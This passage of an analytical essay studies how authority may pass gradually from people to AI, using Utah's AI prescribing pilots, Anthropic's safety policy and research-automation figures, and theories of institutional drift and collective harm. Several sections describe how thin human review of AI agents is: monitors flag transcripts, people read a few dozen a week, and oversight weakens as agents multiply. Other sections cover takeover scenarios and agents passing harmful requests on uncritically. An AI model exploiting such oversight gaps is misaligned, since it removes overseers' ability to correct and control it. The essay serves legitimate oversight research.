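The dates in the table may differ from the dates on which anyone lost authority. In January, Becker's Hospital Review described the Doctronic pilot as operating without physician involvement. In July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. But in October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. An assessor who dated the end of human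 sign-off to the launch would have been wrong by at least nine months.

With Nolla, the agreement sets the timetable. According to HealthDay, a physician must approve each prescription in advance until the AI has treated 100 patients. The AI then prescribes for another 400 on its own, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions monthly. Advance approval therefore ends at the 101st patient without any official having to decide anything at that point, because the relevant decision was the earlier one to accept this schedule.

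August AI and Expect Fitness, by contrast, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so officials have to decide again then, with the results of the pilot available. The same state offices announced both designs on the same day. The number of decisions depends partly on how the contract is written. An analyst would count one for Nolla and at least two for August AI, although patients might end up with much the same amount of human review.

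The reviews also give a rough idea of what doctors' approval has been doing. In Doctronic's first five months, TechTarget reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

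| What the AI did | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Referred to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

If the AI acted alone and performed as it did in the pilot, about 65 patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal that a doctor would have held back for more information. Many of those renewals might be harmless. Origo notes that the results cover a limited number of cases and are based on reports from participating doctors. Those doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement cannot show how often the AI failed to ask the right question.

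The formal record can be misleading here too. Nolla's chief executive says each of the company's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. An auditor checking the signatures would find a human prescriber on every one.

### Would refusal have made a difference?

Had Utah turned Doctronic down, doctors there would have gone on handling these renewals without the company's AI, at least for a time, so the choice clearly mattered in Utah. Its effect on American medicine over ten years is much harder to judge. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic was also talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and another state might have gone first. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

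Utah's decision to pilot AI prescribing might have encouraged states that would otherwise have waited. The evidence doesn't yet show whether it did, because the pilot is less than a year old and nobody can observe what would have happened if Utah had refused. Comparing states that adopt AI prescribing with similar states that reject it might eventually help. Until then, Utah is better evidence that these decisions are on record than that deciding differently would have changed the outcome.

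### Decisions at AI companies

Identifiable people still exercise some authority inside the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how these companies are delegating their own research to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It divides research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Delegation has gone furthest in doing the work and least far in making decisions.

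Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make decisions such as whether to approve an expensive training run, release a model, or weaken the oversight of AI agents. An event tree could easily include these decisions, and it could also include a company's decision to let an AI agent give such approvals in future. Pistillo and colleagues think companies may start delegating such decisions soon, and they see early signs in one Anthropic project where the only meaningful human role was setting the direction.

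Human review is harder to fit into the same tree. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review around 0.0001% of agent activity or less. If agents did twice as much work and people still read 50 transcripts a week, that share would halve without anyone changing a rule. Somebody would have decided to run more agents, but they might not have been thinking about oversight.

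### Where nobody has to sign

Utah's record is unusually clear because the law already required a licensed person to prescribe. Officials had to sign an agreement to waive that requirement, which gave the licensing board something specific to oppose. Much of the work that AI takes over has no such legal requirement, so a manager, for example, doesn't need a waiver to stop reading an AI's market reports before acting on them.

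Lawmakers could require explicit decisions in more places. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for a model in American administrative law, which governs how Congress hands power to expert agencies. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies have to give their true reasons and consider public comments. Courts can check whether an agency did these things even when they can't judge the technical merits of its decision.

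Caputo would apply similar rules when people delegate decisions about governing AI to AI systems. For example, an AI might propose a threshold at which a company should test a model for dangerous abilities, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. This is advice about how delegation should happen, not evidence of how it usually happens. Still, the claim about records could become truer over time if more institutions had to write down what they delegate and to whom.

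Authority can still shift after an agreement is signed. TechTarget cites a commentary on the Utah pilot in which Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns of "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted an AI system, she argues, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start. If an update made Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for patients with a mild symptom, when it used to refer them to a doctor, doctors would lose that decision without any change to the agreement with the state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority.

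Lawyers and journalists write about laws, agreements and protests, so a list compiled from their reports will consist of acts. It could not have included a clinic where doctors gradually stopped questioning the AI and nobody signed anything. A fairer test of the record claim would be to repeat the benefits office's planted-error check at a random sample of clinics that use AI, and then look for a decision behind every decline.

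## What is the case that no single step is decisive or harmful?

Even if researchers studied a random sample of clinics and found a dated decision behind every loss of doctors' authority, critics of event-based models could still object to the models, because they doubt that any one of those decisions caused the harm.

The case consists of three separate arguments. The replacement argument is that anyone who refuses to delegate loses out to someone who does, so refusing changes little. The harmlessness argument is that each step is useful or neutral and only the total is bad. The interaction argument is that the harm comes from how changes in the economy, the state and culture combine, so the harm is not in any single step within one of them. These arguments bear differently on three claims: that losses of authority match decisions (the record claim), that choosing otherwise would have changed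 what followed (the difference claim), and that probabilities assigned to acts predict outcomes better than an index of control does (the model claim).

### Firms that refuse

Kulveit and colleagues predict that holdouts will be displaced, and *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a story about how this could happen across a whole economy. In the story, software that advises managers turns out to be good enough to direct their staff itself. Companies that automate more of their work make deals faster and sell more cheaply. Some companies keep human workers on principle and fall behind. Meanwhile, the quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

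Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mostly with one another, until they can operate without outside input. Critch and Russell call this a production web. The web starts to do more harm than good at some point, but the characters find it hard to tell when. By the time everybody agrees that this has happened, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it.

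An earlier essay by Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), varies the story to show how little depends on any particular step. The versions differ in whether AI takes over management or engineering first, and in whether companies abandon human-run banks or the banks automate to keep up, but they all end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted catches up with the others, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her alone.

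Such a process is hard to represent in an event tree. Suppose AI could take over five functions of an economy in any of 120 orders, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance that AI takes over all five is then 60%, but an analyst who wrote out only the five most obvious orders would report 2.5%. Grouping all the orders together would avoid this mistake, but the analyst would then be estimating the strength of competition rather than the probability of particular acts. This counts against the model claim but doesn't refute it, because some acts might still be useful signs of how strong the competition is.

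The replacement argument weakens the difference claim most. If competition works as it does in the story, no single company's refusal affects whether the production web forms. A law that binds every competitor could affect it, because it would change what all of them stand to lose by refusing. But in one of Critch's versions, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind, so even a national law might only move the problem from companies to countries. The argument doesn't affect the record claim, since every purchase of the software has a date and a buyer.

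*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) applies similar reasoning to organisations that can still switch their AI off. If an organisation that uses its off switch loses ground to those that never do, its owners learn not to use it, and they lose real authority over the AI while keeping formal authority. GideonF also describes voluntary handovers. An owner might come to believe that switching an AI off is like killing it, or that AI would govern better than people. A board member might vote to remove the switch for fear that other members will misuse it. In those cases, a different choice could matter a great deal.

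The argument also depends on human oversight costing firms more than it earns them. If human review adds 3% to a firm's costs and customers will pay 5% more for reviewed work, a firm that drops the review is at a disadvantage. Critch acknowledges research on industries where competition has raised standards. His production web scenario is fictional and shows only that the mechanism makes sense.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

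In one real case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a safety policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report, says the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

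The decision gave no authority to an AI system, so it wasn't a step in gradual disempowerment. But it helps test whether competition makes an organisation give up a restraint it had chosen. It is also a very clear entry in a record of decisions, because the body that acted could have kept the old policy, and Anthropic's changelog gives exact dates for the change and for four further revisions by 8 July.

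Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the result is worse for everybody. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training wouldn't help anyone, according to Futurism. In effect, the company was denying that pausing alone would achieve its purpose.

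The same policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen". No rival had displaced Anthropic for keeping its promise, so the company acted on a forecast. Fear of replacement can make a company behave as if the threat were real, and in that respect the case fits the argument. But the case can't show the forecast was right, and a company that wants to keep building models has an interest in believing its own restraint would achieve nothing.

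Competition also wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) blamed unclear capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. It also reported some success with acting alone. Since May 2025 it had run stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's original policy. They might have done so anyway. On a simple replacement argument, rivals would be expected to exploit a company that bound itself, but here they partly followed it.

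The promise was always less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by somebody at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anyone forecasting whether the promise would last should therefore have watched the other developers as well as Anthropic. Under the new policy, some commitments explicitly apply only when Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

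### Steps that nobody can feel

The harmlessness argument applies even without competitors. Philosophers have studied it through invented cases, and the best known is from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on their victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day every victim is in severe pain. The torturers then switch to pressing a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. When each has pressed the button, the victims are in the same pain as before, yet no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

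Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because each takes part in a set of acts that together cause terrible harm. A thousand companies that each removed one human check might be acting wrongly for a similar reason.

Critch and Russell make a comparable point about lead in food. A single meal can contain too little lead for anyone to notice, while the lead from many meals slowly damages people's mental health. But a laboratory can measure the lead in each meal. If human control works like this, each delegation does a small amount of harm, and an assessor could add up the amounts. The argument that no step is harmful is stronger if each step does no harm at all than if it does too little to notice.

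Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) poses the problem with only one person. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can stay at his current setting or accept $10,000 to go up by one, but he can never go back down. Taking the money looks sensible every week, yet at the top setting he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to zero. The director who enlarges the benefits office's batches one case at a time is making much the same trade.

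Quinn's case casts doubt only on the difference claim, since stopping one week earlier would have left the man feeling the same. It doesn't count against the record claim, because each of his choices has a date and he could have stopped at any of them. It doesn't count against the model claim either, because the number of turns he has taken is also the setting on the device. When steps are equal and simply add up, a list of acts contains the same information as a measure of the condition.

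Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though going one step further will then seem worthwhile. The choice of a plan would make a difference that no single turn does. Anthropic's old policy resembled such a plan, with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a binary trigger. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher capability levels. Unlike the self-torturer, Anthropic also had to think about what its rivals would do.

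### Does some step have to trigger the harm?

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that cases like Parfit's include a step that does make a difference. If a victim reports no pain at the bottom setting and agony at the top, his report must change at some turn of the switch in between, and Kagan says that turn made a difference he could feel. Nobody knows in advance which turn that will be, so each one carries a risk. If one step in 100 triggers a loss of size *L*, and all are equally likely to be that step, each carries an expected loss of *L*/100.

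If Kagan is right, the difference claim still holds as a claim about probabilities. An analyst could also assign every step a small probability, as a probabilistic risk assessment requires.

But the fraction 1/100 depends on what everybody else does. Suppose there are 100 firms, and people lose control if 60 or more of them delegate. One firm's choice then matters only if exactly 59 of the other 99 delegate. The chance of that varies enormously with what the firm expects of the others:

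| Expectation about the other 99 firms | Chance that exactly 59 delegate | Expected loss if this firm delegates too |
|---|---|---|
| Every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely | 1% | *L*/100 |
| Each delegates with probability 60%, independently | About 8% | About *L*/12 |
| Each delegates with probability 90%, independently | About 2 in a quadrillion | Practically zero |

The bottom row shows what strong competition would produce. Nearly every firm delegates, the total goes well past 60, and no single firm's choice has a meaningful expected effect. Kagan's reply is therefore weakest under strong competition, which is also when the replacement argument is strongest. The reply has more force if the firm is unsure how strong the pressure is. A firm that thinks delegation rates of 60% and 90% are equally likely should still assign a 4% chance to its choice being decisive.

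In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky questions whether there has to be a trigger at all. "Severe pain" has no sharp boundary, so a victim may change his answer at a certain setting without feeling anything different. He might call the pain severe at setting 412 today and at setting 430 tomorrow, because he has to start somewhere. If the harm doesn't begin at any particular setting, no turn has a chance of reaching that setting, and *L*/100 cannot be calculated. Nefsky later argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, but that argument concerns how to divide responsibility and does not strengthen the difference claim.

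### How vague is "in control"?

Human control is vaguer than pain, because people disagree about what to measure. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim complained that the literature on gradual disempowerment doesn't clearly define the control people are supposed to lose. In the most extreme sense, people are in control if anything humanity unanimously chose would happen. In a more ordinary sense, they are in control if a majority of citizens can get what they want. But if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to turn off a data centre today, they couldn't reliably force it to, because laws and procedures protect the company. People have therefore already lost control by the ordinary standard, though they might keep it until very late by the unanimous one.

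Another commenter asked whether people need to control the whole of civilisation, including AI systems, or only their own part of it. David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, seem to differ over how abrupt the change would be. Krueger replied to Manheim that he leans towards seeing the process as a continuation of historical trends, and that Duvenaud would stress how things change once humans become redundant. If Duvenaud is right, humans becoming redundant may be close to a trigger, although it is also unclear exactly when humans would count as redundant.

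Not knowing where a threshold lies is different from there being no threshold. A good deal of Anthropic's experience with capability thresholds was of the first kind. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Better tests might fix this, and until then Kagan's arithmetic is a reasonable way to express the uncertainty. But if the phrase "in control" has no exact cutoff, no test could find the point at which people stop being in control.

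Unclear thresholds also create a practical problem. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but found that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. If replacement is a real danger, a cautious company has to persuade the others.

Because "loss of control" is vague, the difference claim's question of whether refusing would have prevented it may have no definite answer. An assessor can get one by choosing a more precise outcome, such as whether the benefits office could decide a week's claims without AI. The record claim likewise needs a standard for what counts as a loss, and the model claim needs a precise outcome because a Brier score requires an outcome of 0 or 1. An index of control can describe a slow decline without identifying the moment control was lost, but anyone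 who uses it to forecast whether people will lose control must still choose a threshold.

### Harm between sectors

The effects of turning Quinn's dial add up, but Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, the state and culture to interact. They think other remedies besides redistribution could also backfire. If governments regulated culture to protect people from manipulative AI content, they would gain power over how citizens understand the world. If voters gained more power over the government to compensate, any influence that AI-driven culture had on voters would affect the government more.

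In a hypothetical country, the government depends on its citizens to staff the police and to pay taxes on their wages, which supply 60% of its revenue. In 2030 the interior minister replaces most officers with drones and surveillance systems. Citizens keep some leverage because the government still needs their taxes. Over the next ten years, companies replace their workers with AI, and wage taxes fall to 15% of revenue. After both changes, the government needs its citizens for very little.

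The minister's order was a decision event, but it did limited harm in 2030. Each round of layoffs had a date and a manager who could have waited, but none of those managers was deciding how much leverage citizens should have over the state. Citizens lost most of that leverage during a decade when no official act addressed it. This counts against the record claim, while the replacement and harmlessness arguments do not. If parliament had moved the tax burden from wages to AI companies in a single vote, the record would contain a matching act, but a legislator would have had to consider the police to understand what she was giving up.

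The difference claim is more plausible. The harm requires both changes, so keeping human police might have prevented it even after the layoffs. The minister's order therefore mattered more than anyone could have told from its immediate effects.

A probabilistic risk assessment can represent combinations like this, but the analyst has to find them first. If there are ten important changes in each of three sectors, 300 pairs of changes cross a boundary between sectors, and an analyst at the interior ministry has little reason to examine most of them. An index could also miss the danger if it averaged one score for taxes and another for policing. The interaction argument therefore makes the model claim harder to satisfy, but it doesn't settle that claim in favour of either method.

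*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Critch and Russell's real example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later intervened and reversed the damage. The crash was brief and confined to one sector, so it is only weak evidence about slow changes across the economy and the state.

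### An accumulation with a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes a position between the two sides. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI abruptly seizing the world's resources, with an accumulative one. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most of the damage is gradual, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but an analyst could still put the triggering event in a tree.

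Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and recordings have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Household devices have become entry points for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to work together to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

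The attack fits well in an event tree, but its probability is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose an attack of this size happens once in 50 years. If a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of collapsing after one, the risk of collapse is 2 in 100,000 per year. If a weakened society has a 30% chance, the risk is 600 in 100,000. The 300-fold difference comes entirely from the condition of the society. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety, similarly described accidents as the end of a slow drift towards the limits of safe operation.

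The attack isn't a decision event either, because the attackers don't transfer authority to anyone. Stopping it would make a difference that year. But a society that stayed weak for 50 years would have about a 64% chance of facing at least one such attack, so stopping one might only postpone the collapse. Reversing some of the earlier damage would help against every such attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that a simpler model would leave out how AI actually affects society. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. She concedes that researchers don't know which early signs would show that a society is close to a critical threshold.

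Her trigger also fails in scenarios that end without a collapse, such as relative disempowerment, because an analyst waiting for an event like the 2040 blackouts would have nothing to enter in the tree.

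## Can authority pass to AI without an explicit decision?

Political scientists have a theory of how power can move inside an institution whose written rules hardly change. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* begins with Britain's House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this assembly of hereditary aristocrats, but no government ever did. A Liberal government limited its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one sharply cut the number of hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

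A government introduced each of those reforms on a particular date, so the Lords example fits the view that gradual change consists of decisions. But the theory also covers rules that stop working even though nobody changes them. Human sign-off could become ineffective in this way, with officials still approving every decision long after they have stopped influencing any of them.

### Four kinds of gradual change

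Mahoney and Thelen distinguish displacement, layering, drift and conversion, building on a list that Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck published in a 2005 book. Streeck argued in the book's introduction that scholars without the right tools tended to understate change or dismiss it as minor adjustment.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen quickly, as in a revolution, or slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones, and more and more people switched to them.

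Layering adds new rules on top of or beside old ones. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, which they hoped would gradually become more important. A school system that introduces vouchers may keep its neighbourhood schools but find it harder to sustain them.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) used the idea to explain how Americans lost protection against economic risks although most public social programmes had survived attempts to cut them. Jobs and families had become less secure, and Congress had not updated the programmes.

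In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act. Congress passed the Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade", but companies persuaded federal courts that workers who organised unions were restraining trade too.

Only displacement removes the old rule, so an assessor who looked for repealed sign-off requirements would miss the other three kinds of change. Utah's AI prescription pilots are an example of layering, because the state kept its law on who may prescribe and added a way to suspend it for chosen companies.

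### Which rules are most exposed

Two conditions are supposed to determine which kind of change occurs. One is how easily opponents can block a formal change to the rule, and the other is how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing it. Hacker and Mahoney and Thelen use roughly the same two conditions but disagree about where they lead:

| Kind of change | Hacker expects it where | Mahoney and Thelen expect it where |
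|---|---|---|
| Displacement (Hacker's "revision") | Formal change is easy and discretion is high | Opponents have weak vetoes and discretion is low |
| Layering | Formal change is easy and discretion is low | Opponents have strong vetoes and discretion is low |
| Drift | Formal change is hard and discretion is low | Opponents have strong vetoes and discretion is high |
| Conversion | Formal change is hard and discretion is high | Opponents have weak vetoes and discretion is high |

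Hacker considers people who want to get rid of a policy but don't have the votes. They can bend a loosely worded policy to their own purposes (conversion) or let a precisely worded one become outdated (drift). Mahoney and Thelen point out that someone powerful enough to veto a repeal can often veto a new interpretation too, which makes conversion difficult. That person may still fail to prevent drift, because keeping a rule effective takes continual work.

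They agree that drift is likely where formal change is hard. Their disagreement over discretion matters less for human sign-off than it might seem, because a typical sign-off rule strictly requires approval but leaves the review to the signer's discretion. For example, "A doctor must approve each prescription" does not specify how long the doctor must spend on the file, so a doctor can sign without reading it.

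### Layering in Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

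The share of research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

Much of the arrangement behind these numbers is layering. Anthropic kept human supervision and added AI agents beneath it, along with automated monitors to watch the agents. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate monitor selects the few dozen transcripts that people read each week.

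Anthropic could presumably say when each monitor launched. The rise from under 1% to 26%, however, came from many choices by employees about how much of a particular task to hand over. None of those employees needed to decide what share of the company's research Claude should lead.

But the index is weak evidence about authority, because it measures who does the work. A researcher who sets the goal and can reject the result may still have the final say. Anthropic also compiled the figures itself from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. If the models overstated Claude's role in both months, the level would be too high, but the rise could still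 be real.

New layers can also strengthen human control. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code. If a company in that position hired more reviewers, accepted the delay or handed some of the review to software, a manager would have to make that choice. But reviewers can also start reading faster without a manager deciding that they should.

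### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) explained how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority over the outcome. In Park's summary of their argument (*Behavioural feasible set*, 2026), real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A boss who knows less about a proposal than her subordinate does will often do best to approve it.

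Suppose a bank manager must decide on every loan application, and software recommends whether to approve each one. She gets 100 applications a week and has time to investigate 20. For the other 80 she has no information of her own, so she accepts the recommendation. She has formal authority over all 100 loans but real authority over at most 20. If the bank starts receiving 1,000 applications a week, her real authority shrinks from 20% of the loans to 2%, although her job description hasn't changed and she works just as hard.

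She is being reasonable, because if the software is usually right, overruling it without investigating would make the bank's decisions worse. Real authority can therefore pass to the software even when everyone acts sensibly and nobody intends it.

### Drift: the signature stays and the review shrinks

Regulators have a similar problem without AI. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, mention agencies whose number of inspectors does not grow with the population. Such an agency keeps its legal powers, but each inspector has more to inspect, so enforcement weakens.

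In management research, a span of control is the number of subordinates one person can supervise effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that organisations need to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. An organisation that never works this out will still have some number of agents per person, and that number will rise whenever it adds agents faster than staff.

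Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how much review an AI system needs to reach a quality target. It implies that

share of correct decisions = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *r*

where *a* is the share the AI gets right unaided, *c* is the share of its errors that a reviewer catches in the cases she reads, and *r* is the share of cases she reads. In one of Azevedo's examples the AI is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they could catch, and the target is 80%. Reviewers then have to read about 85% of cases.

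Now suppose an office has just enough officials to meet that target with 1,000 cases a week, which means they can read 855 cases. The caseload grows, nobody hires more officials, and they sign the remaining cases unread:

| Cases a week | Share signed | Share read | Share decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 43% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 21% | 61% |

Officials sign every case, and the office made no decision about oversight between the first row and the last. It only accepted more cases, from people who may never have heard of the sign-off rule. The formula is theoretical, and Azevedo tested the framework mainly in simulations. The formula also assumes that officials keep catching the same share of errors in the files they read, which is optimistic if they are tired.

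In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have studied the patients' records before signing the rejections.

A legislator could fairly describe this as drift, because laws in many states that call for a doctor's review remained in force. But someone at Cigna had to introduce a system that let doctors sign that quickly. An analyst with access to the company's records could probably find out when that happened, but would find no comparable event in the office whose caseload quadrupled.

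Reviewers can also lose influence over cases they do look at. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when the evidence points the other way. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82% to 46%.

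The radiologists had the scans in front of them and were free to reject every suggestion. Hiring more reviewers would fix the problem at the office in the table, but it might not help the radiologists. The experiment covers one task over a short period, so it can't show whether people become more or less deferential over years of working with the same system.

### Why the records can mislead

Reviewers who do their job well can cause a different problem, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose an AI system gets two-thirds of its cases right and reviewers catch and correct 70% of its errors. The finished decisions are then right 90% of the time. A manager who judges the AI by the finished decisions will think it is about 35% better than it is, and may cut the review as a result. Cutting it would be a decision event, but the manager would have mistaken the reviewers' corrections for the AI's own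 accuracy.

When something goes wrong, an investigation usually starts with the person who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

A list of decisions compiled from accident reports or court cases can identify the wrong decision as the decisive one. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong drug, and a doctor with 400 approvals to get through that afternoon signs it. The report will probably record that the doctor approved the prescription. An analyst who lists that approval as the decisive act names the person with the least real authority in the chain and leaves out whoever decided how many approvals a doctor has to give in an afternoon.

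### Conversion: from advice to decision

Drift needs a change in circumstances, such as a growing caseload, while conversion needs people who use the system for something new, and their motives can be good. Mahoney and Thelen recount that Congress deliberately gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak powers in 1964, but the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court. Judges interpreted the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

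For AI, the worrying case is a tool that an organisation approves to give advice and then relies on to make decisions. Park describes how this could happen. Managers use AI to sort incoming cases, suggest options, summarise long documents and test their reasoning, and each use saves them time. But Park argues that once the system regularly proposes an action with a plausible justification, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement".

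Suppose a company buys software to advise on hiring. The software ranks 400 applicants, and a manager reads the top five applications and chooses one. The company can truthfully say that a person makes every appointment, but the software has in effect rejected 395 people, because nobody read their applications. If the manager used to read all 400 and treat the ranking as a second opinion, the software has gone from advising to deciding, though nobody changed what it was approved to do.

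Whether this counts as a decision event depends on how the manager's habits changed. If she announced one Monday that she would read only the top five, an analyst could date the change. If she read 400 applications in the first year, 150 in the second and 40 in the third, no particular week marks the change. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may pass harmful requests down a chain in the same uncritical way. A manager could develop a similar habit towards her software, even though she is supposed to be in charge of it.

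Some of the authority may go to the company that sells the AI. Park points out that a customer can change its instructions to a commercial model but cannot undo the vendor's training. To measure how much this matters, he gave four models 20 business scenarios with two options each and tested whether legitimate pressures, such as a crisis, could make a model change its recommendation. Two of the four were versions of Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

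Park expresses the difficulty of changing a recommendation as a distance between probabilities. If a model picks option B with probability *p*, moving it to the point of indifference requires a shift of at least

½ ln(0.5/*p*) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − *p*))

This is 0.51 for a model that picks B 90% of the time and 1.61, about three times as much, for one that picks B 99% of the time. A customer whose vendor allows a shift of only 1.0 could reverse the first model's preference but not the second's.

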